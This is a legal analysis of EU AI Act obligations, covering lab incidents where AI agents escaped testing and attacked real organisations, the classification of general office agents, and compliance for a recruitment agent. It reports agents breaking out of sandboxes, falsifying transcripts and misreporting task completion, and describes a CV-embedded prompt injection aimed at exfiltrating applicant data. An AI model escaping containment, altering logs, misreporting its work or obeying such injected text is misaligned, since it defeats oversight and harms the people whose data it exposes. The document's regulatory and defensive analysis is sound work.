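Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on any model or system before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Recital 25 states the aim of protecting scientific freedom and extends the exclusion to testing for commercial products. The legislators seem to have intended to exclude internal evaluations of unreleased models.

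Article 2(8) does not exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the Act, but the agents' accidental escape does not fit the definition of such testing well. Article 3(57) defines it as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data. The agents did act in the real world, but OpenAI had built a closed environment and wanted them to stay inside it.

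The Commission favours a broader reading. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, replied that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing, and that treating an escaped agent as put into service is "a bit of a stretch". Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises it.

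Scannell's argument is stronger. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, "placing on the market" and "putting into service" both require someone to supply a system or model, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face.

The Commission has a stronger argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The Code of Practice also calls for measures "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites these passages but warns that they concern what a provider must do before releasing a model that the Act covers, and do not settle whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company.

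On that question, Pistillo argues that a company can put a system into service by using it internally, because Article 3(11) includes supply "for own use in the Union". This argument would help the Commission little here, because OpenAI's report describes a research model that a small number of staff used for internal research, and it is unclear whether any of them worked in the EU. Pistillo also accepts that testing before internal deployment arguably falls outside the Act, as do systems used solely for scientific research.

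### Why it matters which model acted

The agents ran on two models. The internal research model drove most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Redwood Research. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one.

Article 2(8) excludes only activity before market placement, so it does not exclude these tests if Sol was already available to EU customers when they ran. The duties in Chapter V apply to the model regardless of the filters and instructions around it, so OpenAI would have a weak objection if it argued that the tested agents lacked the safeguards that customers get.

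Sol therefore gives the AI Office a fairly secure basis for investigating only a small part of what happened. Whether the Office can investigate the rest may depend on how the two models are related. Under the Commission's guidelines on the model rules, a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run, the initial training that gives it general abilities. Anything the same provider later develops from that run counts as the same model. If the research model and Sol share a pre-training run, the Commission could treat the whole attack as part of the life cycle of a model on the market. A court might not accept this, because the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research before they are placed on the market.

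### Whether OpenAI had to report a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act sets no deadline in days for these providers, but the Safety and Security chapter of the Code does. Its deadlines run from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

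| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the escape or theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

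The provider must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

OpenAI, which signed the Code, linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and so had until 25 July to report. It seems to have met that deadline. On 31 July, a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public, according to the news report *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. It is less clear whether OpenAI's notice contained everything the Code requires, such as the chain of events and an analysis of the cause.

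The five-day reporting deadline began only when OpenAI discovered its agents' role, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. A provider with poor monitoring therefore gets more time to report, and the deadline never starts for one that doesn't find out. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the independent experts on the Commission's scientific panel raised the concern that many incidents may go unreported.

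Whether the Act itself required a report depends on Article 3(49). It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several listed harms. The agents, with their tools and software, were arguably AI systems. The harms are harder to establish:

- **Death or serious harm to health.** Neither company reported any.
- **Critical infrastructure.** A platform for sharing AI models probably does not qualify. Even if it did, the disruption would have to be irreversible, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion.
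- **Property or the environment.** Hugging Face had to investigate and replace credentials, which costs money. But copying data is not obviously harm to property, and the Act does not define how serious the harm must be.
- **Fundamental rights.** The agents collected login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and read private data. If this included personal data of people in the EU, the incident may have led to a breach of data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

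The last possibility is the most plausible, but it depends on whose data the agents took. When it published its disclosure, Hugging Face was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data.

The break-in thus clearly belongs in the Code's five-day category but may not be a serious incident under the Act, whose definition the Code cannot widen. A signatory that did not report it would break its commitment under the Code but not necessarily the law, and a provider that had not signed could argue that it had no duty to report. The exclusion for testing also makes it less certain that the Act requires a report, but Recital 115 supports such a duty, since it refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model".

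### The Commission's inquiries

Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, the first regulatory step under the Act. The Commission confirmed this on 1 September. The Star (2026), in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, noted that such requests can precede a formal investigation.

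By October, attention had narrowed to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its Claude models reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, listed the topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

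On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 6 December, said the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had announced neither an investigation nor a finding that either company broke the law.

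Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory is more promising than the comparison with an escaped virus, because the Commission would not have to show that OpenAI placed the escaped agents on the market. The Commission would still have to connect the failure to a model that the Act covers.

Timing is also an obstacle, because the model duties already applied in July but the power to fine providers began only about three weeks after the break-in. A provider fined for conduct in July could object that penalties cannot apply retroactively. The Commission would have a stronger case against a failure that continued into August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the provider had not corrected.

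### What records a provider would need

To answer the AI Office, a provider in OpenAI's position would need evidence on several points.

| What the AI Office would ask | Records that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Which model acted, and was it on the EU market? | The model version behind each agent, its training history and its EU release date |
| What did the agents do? | Full transcripts, along with network and access logs |
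| Had the provider assessed the risk? | The assessment made before the test, a list of disabled safeguards and the name of whoever approved them |
| When did the provider know? | Each alert, who saw it, what they decided and why |
| Whom did the incident affect? | The accounts and data the agents reached, and the location of the people and organisations concerned |

The decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue shows why the record of alerts matters. If the responders wrote down their reasons, the AI Office can judge whether those reasons were sensible given what the responders knew. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to reconstruct them from memory. In late May, an internal team had also seen agents using a message board, but the people who led the July response did not know how significant this was.

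Investigators cannot rely on transcripts alone. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, for example by making it look as though they had run a different command. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. An investigator could settle such a disagreement only with separate logs that the agents could not change.

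The volume of evidence is also a problem. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. The AI Office has a small evaluation unit and would probably have to rely on such agents too.

### Duties that begin with a sale

A conformity assessment would not have prevented the break-in, because these agents were neither on sale nor intended for a use listed in Annex III. Even when a product does need an assessment, the provider may have run the riskiest version months earlier. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold, so a check at the point of sale would have examined the much safer version.

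There are still good reasons to exempt testing. Developers have to switch off safeguards to learn what a model can do, and Article 55 requires adversarial testing of the most capable models. If every test carried the full duties of a product launch, some developers might test less. The exemption also leaves other laws in place. Article 2(8) requires research and testing to comply with applicable EU law, so data-protection rules can apply to an escaped agent even if the AI Act does not. National laws against hacking can apply too.

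But those laws mostly deal with harm after it has happened and do not require a developer to show beforehand that its test environment is secure. Pistillo notes that California's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. With a similar clause in the AI Act, there would be no need to argue about whether an escaped agent had been put into service. The clause would need to cover testing as well as everyday internal use, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

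## A general-purpose agent sold for any use

Firm A, the model developer in the earlier examples, also sells a finished product, an office agent that runs on A's own model. The agent reads its user's mail, searches company files, books rooms and travel, and writes letters and reports. An accountancy firm with 80 employees buys it. The firm's head of personnel puts 200 job applications in a folder and asks the agent to pick the ten best candidates, which it can do with its existing tools.

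Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, but A did not build the agent for recruitment. If the agent is still a high-risk system, A will have to assess it before sale once the Annex III rules apply in December 2027. If it isn't, the accountancy firm may have to do the assessment instead.

### Intended purpose and Annex III

Classification under Annex III depends on the intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. The provider therefore cannot rely on its engineers' unstated intentions. Article 3(13) separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which lies outside the intended purpose.

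Article 6(5) required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. It missed that date and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The guidelines will not bind courts even once final, but market surveillance authorities will probably start from them.

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems intended for recruitment or selection, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Excluding recruitment alone would not solve A's problem, because users can easily put an office agent to other listed uses. A manager might ask it which team members answer clients most slowly, and point 4(b) covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A partner might ask it whether a private client is creditworthy, a use listed in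 point 5(b).

A also cannot avoid the classification by requiring a person to approve every shortlist. The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change what a system is for, and that Article 14 already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. DIHK, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry, wants systems with meaningful human oversight to generally not be classified as high-risk. The Commission's position fits the Act better, because under DIHK's rule providers could escape the high-risk requirements by promising human oversight, which is itself one of those requirements.

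### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A provider can exempt a system that falls within Annex III if the system poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions. Article 6(3) sets four conditions, and meeting one is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
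- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The European Commission wants providers to interpret these conditions narrowly, and its recruitment examples show roughly where it draws the line.

| Task in recruitment | Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| Scheduling interviews and sending reminders | Exempt |
| Acknowledging applications by email | Exempt |
| Organising CV details in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
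| Checking a professional accreditation against an official register | Exempt |
| Writing a job description from qualifications that a recruiter has set | Exempt |
| Writing a job description and choosing the qualifications itself | High-risk |
| Searching websites and CV databases to produce a shortlist | High-risk |
| Scoring or ranking applicants | High-risk |

Ranking applicants does not meet the conditions because it involves a judgement about each one. A ranking that appreciably influences the decision does not qualify, even if recruiters can overrule it.

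An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, so A could not avoid that classification by arguing that a ranking is only preparatory. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability or performance at work. Picking the ten most suitable applicants from their CVs is almost certainly profiling, though sorting people by age or height may not be. A also cannot claim an exception for interview scheduling alone if the same agent is meant to rank applicants, because the Commission would assess the linked functions as a whole.

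If A claims an exception, Article 6(4) requires it to document its assessment before sale and register the system in the EU database. According to the European Commission, the assessment should describe the intended purpose, explain why the system falls within Annex III, identify the condition that applies and show that the system does not profile anyone. An authority can ask for this document at any time. If the authority finds that A misclassified the system to get around the rules, it can fine A as well as order corrections.

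In the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council kept the duty to register but shortened the entry. Providers no longer have to summarize their grounds for the exception or list the member states where they sell the system. A customer can still see which condition A relied on, but not why A thought it applied.

An agent whose purpose lies wholly outside Annex III needs neither the document nor the registration. Oddly, this means the duties for an office agent can depend on how it is advertised. The Commission treats interview scheduling as a recruitment use that qualifies for an exception, so A should document and register that exception if it advertises that its agent books job interviews, but probably need not if it advertises only a calendar function.

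### When a product is sold for everything

A's website might promise help with any office task and never mention recruitment. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft covers products presented as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions". If the provider does not consistently limit such a product or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will deem the product's intended purpose to include those uses, which makes the whole product high-risk. This applies in particular where high-risk uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do.

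The Commission would look at instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, sales material and technical documentation together. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help the provider if its examples or positioning promote them. Any limits on use must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes unless the provider takes coherent steps to exclude those purposes. It adds that many providers advertise their general products for human resources, legal research and public-sector decisions. These providers would have to change how they market their products or put them through conformity assessment.

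The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, a month later than planned. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December, so paragraph 12 remains a proposal. The draft also needs at least one correction, because it still exempts systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026 from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, while the amended Act ties that exemption to the new dates in 2027 and 2028.

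### Industry's objection

Business groups feared that the draft EU guidelines would put general-purpose AI in the high-risk category, according to *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026). The most detailed objection comes from the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses.

BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a September position paper, argues that paragraph 12 turns a test of intended purpose into a test of capability. BSA says that a general-purpose system can by nature do many things, and that no provider can technically block every foreseeable high-risk use. It also argues that Article 25 already covers this situation by making the company that puts a low-risk system to a high-risk use responsible for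 it. BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses.

In its July *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA had also asked the Commission to take contractual limits into account and to give examples of limits that are consistent enough. In its view, a system should not be high-risk if the provider presents it as general-purpose and clearly not as designed for specific high-risk uses.

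The Commission's reasoning has to be inferred from the draft. Because one system can have many purposes, the Commission wants providers to describe the intended uses unambiguously. Providers must also classify a system before selling it, when they cannot yet know what each customer will do. The Commission does not explain why foreseeability should help to define an intended purpose when the Act uses it to define misuse.

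BSA is right about that sentence. Article 25(1)(c) refers to general-purpose systems that are not high-risk, so the legislators must have expected some to exist, even though nearly all general-purpose systems could foreseeably be used to rank job applicants. When the legislators wanted foreseeable outcomes to count, they wrote that into the law. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council banned certain image generators if abusive images are their intended purpose, or if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and adequate safeguards are missing. Article 6 contains no similar wording.

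However, BSA overstates what the draft requires. The Commission asks providers to limit or exclude high-risk uses consistently in what they publish, but does not expressly require them to make every such use impossible. BSA's own proposal would also leave a large gap, because a company could sell an agent to personnel departments, describe it as general-purpose, and leave each small customer to find out whether the agent discriminates. Article 3(12) expressly includes sales material in the definition of intended purpose, so the Commission has a strong legal basis when a provider's advertising contradicts its terms of service.

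### Three versions of the same agent

Suppose A could sell the agent in three ways, with the same model and tools.

Provider A advertises an agent for any office task and sets no limits. Under the draft, the agent is high-risk. A court might disagree if A never mentioned recruitment, but "any office task" naturally includes sorting job applications. A would then have to show that the agent meets Articles 9 to 15 for every high-risk use within its purpose. For recruitment alone, it would need evidence on accuracy and bias across different jobs and groups of applicants. It would need different evidence for credit scoring and exam marking. Few providers could assemble all that for one product, so most would probably exclude these uses.

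**Excluded only in the terms of service.** A's terms forbid using the agent for recruitment, but its website shows the agent comparing CVs, and its sales staff demonstrate this to personnel managers. The agent is high-risk and would probably remain so even if the Commission deleted the disputed sentence. A would be in a worse position than with the unrestricted version, because its terms show that it knew of the problem.

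**Excluded in design and marketing.** A lists the excluded uses in plain words in its instructions, contracts and sales pages. It removes recruitment examples and trains its sales staff on the exclusions. The agent declines to score or rank people for jobs, and A tests whether it still declines when users rephrase the request. This agent is not high-risk, even if a determined user eventually gets it to produce a ranking.

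A provider that consistently excludes high-risk uses in all its materials but adds no technical block falls between the second and third versions. It would probably be safe under the draft, though the sentence on feasible uses leaves some doubt. Adding a block would also help A show that it meant the exclusion. A should keep dated copies of its sales pages, demonstrations, terms and refusal test results, since an authority may question the classification years later.

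| Version | High-risk under the draft? | Who must assess it for recruitment? | Role of the accountancy firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Yes | A, before sale | Deployer |
| Excluded on paper only | Yes | A, before sale | Deployer |
| Excluded in design and marketing | No | The accountancy firm, if it repurposes the agent | Provider |

The more carefully A excludes recruitment, the more responsibility shifts from A to a customer that uses the agent for recruitment anyway.

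### When the customer becomes the provider

If the accountancy firm repurposes the third version to rank applicants, Article 25(1)(c) makes the firm the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, from conformity assessment to registration. Under the 2026 amendments, a firm of its size can use a simplified form for the technical documentation and, if it has no partner or linked companies, meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way.

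It is unclear how much use amounts to a change of purpose. BSA argues that any high-risk use by a customer is enough. On that view, a single request to the agent from the head of personnel could turn an accountancy firm into a provider of high-risk AI. But the Act defines intended purpose by what a provider specifies, and someone who types one request has specified very little. The change of purpose is much clearer if the firm adopts a written procedure for running every vacancy through the agent.

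CDT Europe, a digital-rights organisation, has asked the European Commission to specify when deployers who change a system's purpose take on provider duties, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which would be the natural place to specify this.

Once the firm becomes the provider, A is no longer the provider of that specific system. Under the amended Article 25(2), A must still cooperate closely with the firm by providing documentation, disclosing known failures and giving access for testing. The documentation must be enough to assess compliance with the provider duties in Article 16.

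The most useful information for the accountancy firm may be what A knows about the agent's failures. If A has found that the agent overlooks the second page of long CVs, the firm would be unlikely to discover this from its own 200 applications. A provider that withholds information it is required to share can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

A has no duty to cooperate if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Providers therefore have a strong reason to include such a statement. The statement alone will not keep a broadly marketed agent out of the high-risk category under the draft, but it may end the duty to cooperate. A could still lose the exception if its advertising contradicts the statement, because the specification would then not be clear.

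The exception leaves the accountancy firm with a provider's duties but without the evidence to fulfil them. The firm might rely on the written agreement with suppliers that Article 25(4) requires, since that paragraph has no exception for suppliers who forbid high-risk use. But it would be strange if Article 25(4) required A to provide help that another paragraph lets it refuse, and the amendments do not resolve the conflict. In practice, the firm would do better to rank applicants by hand or buy an agent, like firm B's, that its provider has assessed for recruitment.

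### What an agent must show if it is not high-risk

The third version needs no conformity assessment, but A and its customers still have duties under other parts of the Act.

**Disclosure.** Article 50(1) requires A to design the agent so that people who interact with it directly know that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It is obvious to an employee who opens the agent, but a client who emails the accountancy firm may not realise that the agent wrote and sent the reply by itself. A could have the agent identify itself in its first message to each outsider, since Article 50(5) requires disclosure by the first interaction. If the agent only drafts the reply and an employee checks and sends it, the client is dealing with the employee, so this duty probably does not apply.

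**Marking.** Under Article 50(2), A must mark the text, images, audio and video that the agent generates in a machine-readable way, as far as this is technically feasible. The duty does not apply where the agent assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's material. A must therefore mark a report that the agent writes from a few notes, but not a letter whose spelling it corrects. Marking is hard to preserve because pasting the text into another program can remove any label stored in the file.

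Article 50(4) requires the accountancy firm itself to disclose when text it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as a commentary on tax reform, is AI-generated. This requirement does not apply if someone has reviewed the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. The firm must also disclose deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, audio or video.

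Unlike the high-risk requirements, the disclosure and marking duties are already enforceable.

**Prohibited practices.** Article 5 applies to every AI system, whatever its risk category. It bans inferring employees' emotions from biometric data at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An agent that joins video calls and reports who looked bored would break this rule. The European Commission counts facial expressions and typing rhythm as biometric data, but not the content of typed text. An agent that reads emails and reports which employees sound unhappy might therefore be lawful under Article 5. It could still be high-risk under point 4(b) of Annex III if A intended it to monitor workers.

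If the agent can edit pictures, A must also comply with the new ban on AI-generated child abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The ban applies even though A did not intend such use, if users can readily and repeatedly produce this material and A has no adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list possible measures, including training the model to refuse, filters, abuse detection and reporting channels. A would need test results showing that its safeguards work and a record of how it corrected the misuse that users reported.

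**AI literacy.** A and the accountancy firm must both take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The amended Article 4 states that they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The firm could sensibly run a short course on what the agent may not be used for, which would make an accidental change of purpose less likely.

### Which authority supervises the agent

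The AI Office supervises A's office agent because A developed both the agent and the model. Under the amended Article 75(1), the AI Office supervises A's compliance with all its duties under the Act for that agent, including disclosure and marking.

Some agents, including certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions, stay under national supervision even if one company made both the model and the agent. The AI Office also supervises any AI system built into a very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who developed the model.

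For systems it supervises, the AI Office can demand information, inspect business premises, order access to the system and require a company to preserve data. It can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate. If the agent were high-risk, A would report serious incidents to the AI Office, which would also be responsible for any outside assessment before sale. A national authority that suspects A of a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

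The accountancy firm remains under its national authority as long as it is only a deployer, because the AI Office supervises a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. A complaint about one rejected applicant could therefore lead the AI Office to examine how A designed and sold the agent, and the national authority to examine how the firm used it.

If the accountancy firm becomes the provider by repurposing the agent, it is less clear who supervises the system. A no longer counts as its provider, which suggests that the national authority should supervise it. But Article 75(1) depends on who developed the model and the system, and A developed both, which points to the AI Office. National supervision seems the better reading, because the AI Office received its powers to oversee companies that build systems on their own models, and the accountancy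 firm developed neither the model nor the system.

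## The recruitment agent: assessing harm and building the file

Firm B's recruitment agent runs on firm A's language model. It reads job applications, ranks the candidates, writes to them and books interviews. The hospital, one of B's customers, uses the agent to shortlist nurses. The agent is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, and it cannot qualify for an exception because it profiles applicants.

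From 2 December 2027, B must assess such an agent by internal control before selling it. Article 43(2) requires this procedure for all recruitment systems, so B cannot use a notified body instead. B may pay an auditor for a second opinion, but the audit would not replace B's own assessment.

### Listing what the agent does

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that a provider should start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data and systems it uses, and the people it affects. An inventory for B's agent might look like this:

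| Action | Tools and data | People affected | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads applications | Applicant database; CVs, letters, certificates | Applicants, referees | The agent misreads an unusual CV or follows instructions hidden in it |
| Ranks candidates | A's model; the employer's criteria | Applicants | It favours one group or overlooks a missing licence |
| Writes to candidates | Email account; contact details | Applicants | It rejects the wrong person or reveals someone else's details |
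| Books interviews | Recruiters' calendars | Applicants, recruiters | It offers no time that suits someone with a disability or religious duties |

The inventory also shows which other laws matter. The agent handles personal data at every step, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies, including its limits on solely automated decisions. Because the agent reads candidates' emails, B must also check the EU rules on the confidentiality of communications.

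### From a list of harms to an acceptable risk

Article 9 requires B to manage risks throughout the agent's life. B must identify the known and foreseeable risks the agent poses to health, safety and fundamental rights when employers use it as intended. B must estimate those risks, including under foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. Once the agent is on the market, B must also evaluate any new risks that appear in the monitoring data.

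Most of the risks in recruitment concern fundamental rights, especially non-discrimination and data protection. Health and safety still matter, because an agent that shortlists a nurse whose registration has lapsed could put patients at risk. If employers use the agent to fill apprenticeships, B must consider its effect on applicants under 18. Foreseeable misuse might include asking for "young and energetic" candidates or using the ranking function to decide whom to dismiss.

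Under Article 9(3), the duty covers only risks that B can reasonably reduce through the agent's design or development, or through adequate technical information. B is not responsible, for example, if a manager reads a fair shortlist and then rejects every woman on it.

Suppose B suspects that the agent ranks women below equally qualified men. B must choose its measure and threshold before testing, because Article 9(8) requires "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". B chooses to measure the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates. The agent will pass only if the entire 95% confidence interval for that gap (the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the results) is below four percentage points.

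B writes 1,000 realistic applications from men and copies each one, changing only details that suggest the applicant's sex, such as the first name and a sports club. The agent shortlists 300 of the men's applications and 225 of the women's. The gap is 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7 to 11.3, so the agent fails. An agent that treated both groups alike would produce a gap this large only about once in 7,000 tests. With only 100 applications per group, the same rates would be weak evidence, because chance alone would produce such a gap in more than one test in five.

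The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. If B's customers receive 40,000 applications from women each year, a gap of 7.5 percentage points would keep about 3,000 of them off a shortlist. The harm is also hard to reverse, since rejected applicants rarely learn the reason.

Article 9(5) requires B to do more than warn employers that the agent favours men. B must first eliminate or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for what it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. B therefore adds a separate program that removes names, pronouns and club memberships from applications before they reach the model, and has the model score each job criterion separately.

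B then tests the agent again on 4,000 new pairs, because B used the old ones to adjust the design and they might now understate the gap. The agent shortlists 1,160 men and 1,104 women, or 29% and 27.6%. The gap is now 1.4 points, with an interval from about −0.6 to 3.4, so the agent passes. With only 1,000 pairs, the agent would have failed at the same rates, because the interval would have extended beyond five points.

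B chose the four-point threshold itself, because the AI Act sets no numerical pass mark. Another provider could choose two points or ten, or a different measure. A US guideline from 1978 treated a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of possible discrimination. B's first result, a ratio of 0.75, would have failed that test, and the second, about 0.95, would have passed.

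B must still judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the agent as a whole. A true gap of 1.4 points would keep about 560 women a year off a shortlist. B could defend accepting this gap more easily if it had tried further design changes and found that they made no difference. EU equality law applies separately, so a rejected applicant could still bring a claim, and B's threshold would not decide it.

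Paired tests also miss bias triggered by details that B did not think to change, such as a career break that may suggest an applicant is a mother. Real groups of applicants may also differ in experience, so B should compare how often the agent rejects qualified people in each group. It would need similar tests for age, ethnic origin and disability, and for combinations such as older women, where small samples can hide a large gap.

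### Data the provider did not choose

Article 10 requires that the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system suit the system's purpose, represent the people concerned and contain as few errors and gaps as possible. B did not train the model and will never see most of the text A trained it on.

It is unclear how far Article 10 applies here. Under Article 10(6), only the test data must meet the article's requirements if the provider develops a system without techniques that involve training models. That exemption fits B's agent poorly, since the agent depends on a trained model. But B cannot correct errors in a dataset that A does not share. A workable reading would make B responsible for the data it selects. For A's data, B would have to document what A discloses and test how the data affects the agent.

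If B fine-tunes the model on past hiring decisions, those decisions become training data that B must examine for bias. If an employer has mostly hired men for senior posts, the agent would learn from its decisions to do the same. Under Commission guidelines cited by Nannini and colleagues, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes its provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. A recruitment software firm is unlikely to use that much.

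B's test data should match the places and jobs for which it sells the agent. If B tests the agent only on English CVs from office workers, it learns little about how the agent treats Portuguese nurses. Under Article 42, a system is presumed to comply with this part of Article 10 if the provider has trained and tested it on data that reflect its intended setting. B can meet the testing requirement but probably not the training requirement, because A trained the model for general use.

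Bias tests may need sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, health or religion, which are special categories of personal data under the GDPR. Sex and age are not special categories. The new Article 4a lets B process special categories of data to detect and correct bias, but only if strictly necessary. Nannini and colleagues report that the Commission had proposed the looser test of "necessary". The final text keeps the stricter test.

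B must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, record its reasons and delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. It may not pass the data to anyone else, which is a problem because the agent runs on A's servers. B could keep the labels for ethnic origin on its own computers, send A only the applications and compare the results in-house. However, B would still be passing on sensitive data if the applications themselves revealed a disability or a religion.

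### Accuracy when there is no right answer

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and B must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. A ranking has no single correct answer, so B needs different measures for different actions. B can check whether the agent extracts qualifications correctly, compare the agent's rankings with those of several experienced recruiters, and count emails sent to the wrong person.

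Small error rates add up in an agent that performs several steps. If each of the four actions succeeds 98% of the time and errors are independent, about 78 of every 1,000 applicants would experience at least one error. B would miss this if it reported only the accuracy of the ranking.

Article 15 also requires consistent performance. B could submit the same application ten times to see whether its rank changes, and switch off the calendar service to see whether the agent recovers. B should check the calendar and outbox itself instead of relying on the agent's report. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, cited by Nannini and colleagues, deployed agents reported that they had completed tasks when the underlying systems showed they had not.

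### Why access limits belong outside the model

An applicant could hide instructions in a CV, in white text, for the agent to rank that CV first and email the other applicants' details to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance.

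*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, explains why such attacks are hard to prevent. The agent has permission to read an email inbox, but the inbox also contains text written by strangers. If the agent follows instructions in that text, a stranger can use the authority the employer gave the agent.

B could instruct the model never to disclose applicants' details, but Nannini and colleagues argue that such an instruction is not a security control, because an injection or unexpected model behaviour can defeat it. They want the software around the model to make the forbidden action impossible. For example, an agent that only summarises emails should have a connection that can read messages but cannot send or delete them.

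B could limit its agent's email function to the address on the application being processed and to message templates the employer has approved. It could limit the database connection to applications for one vacancy and provide no delete command. Surapani and colleagues recommend checking permission at every tool call, because a valid login identifies the agent but does not show that it may take this action for this user and task. They list enforcement while an agent is running among the main unsolved problems in the field.

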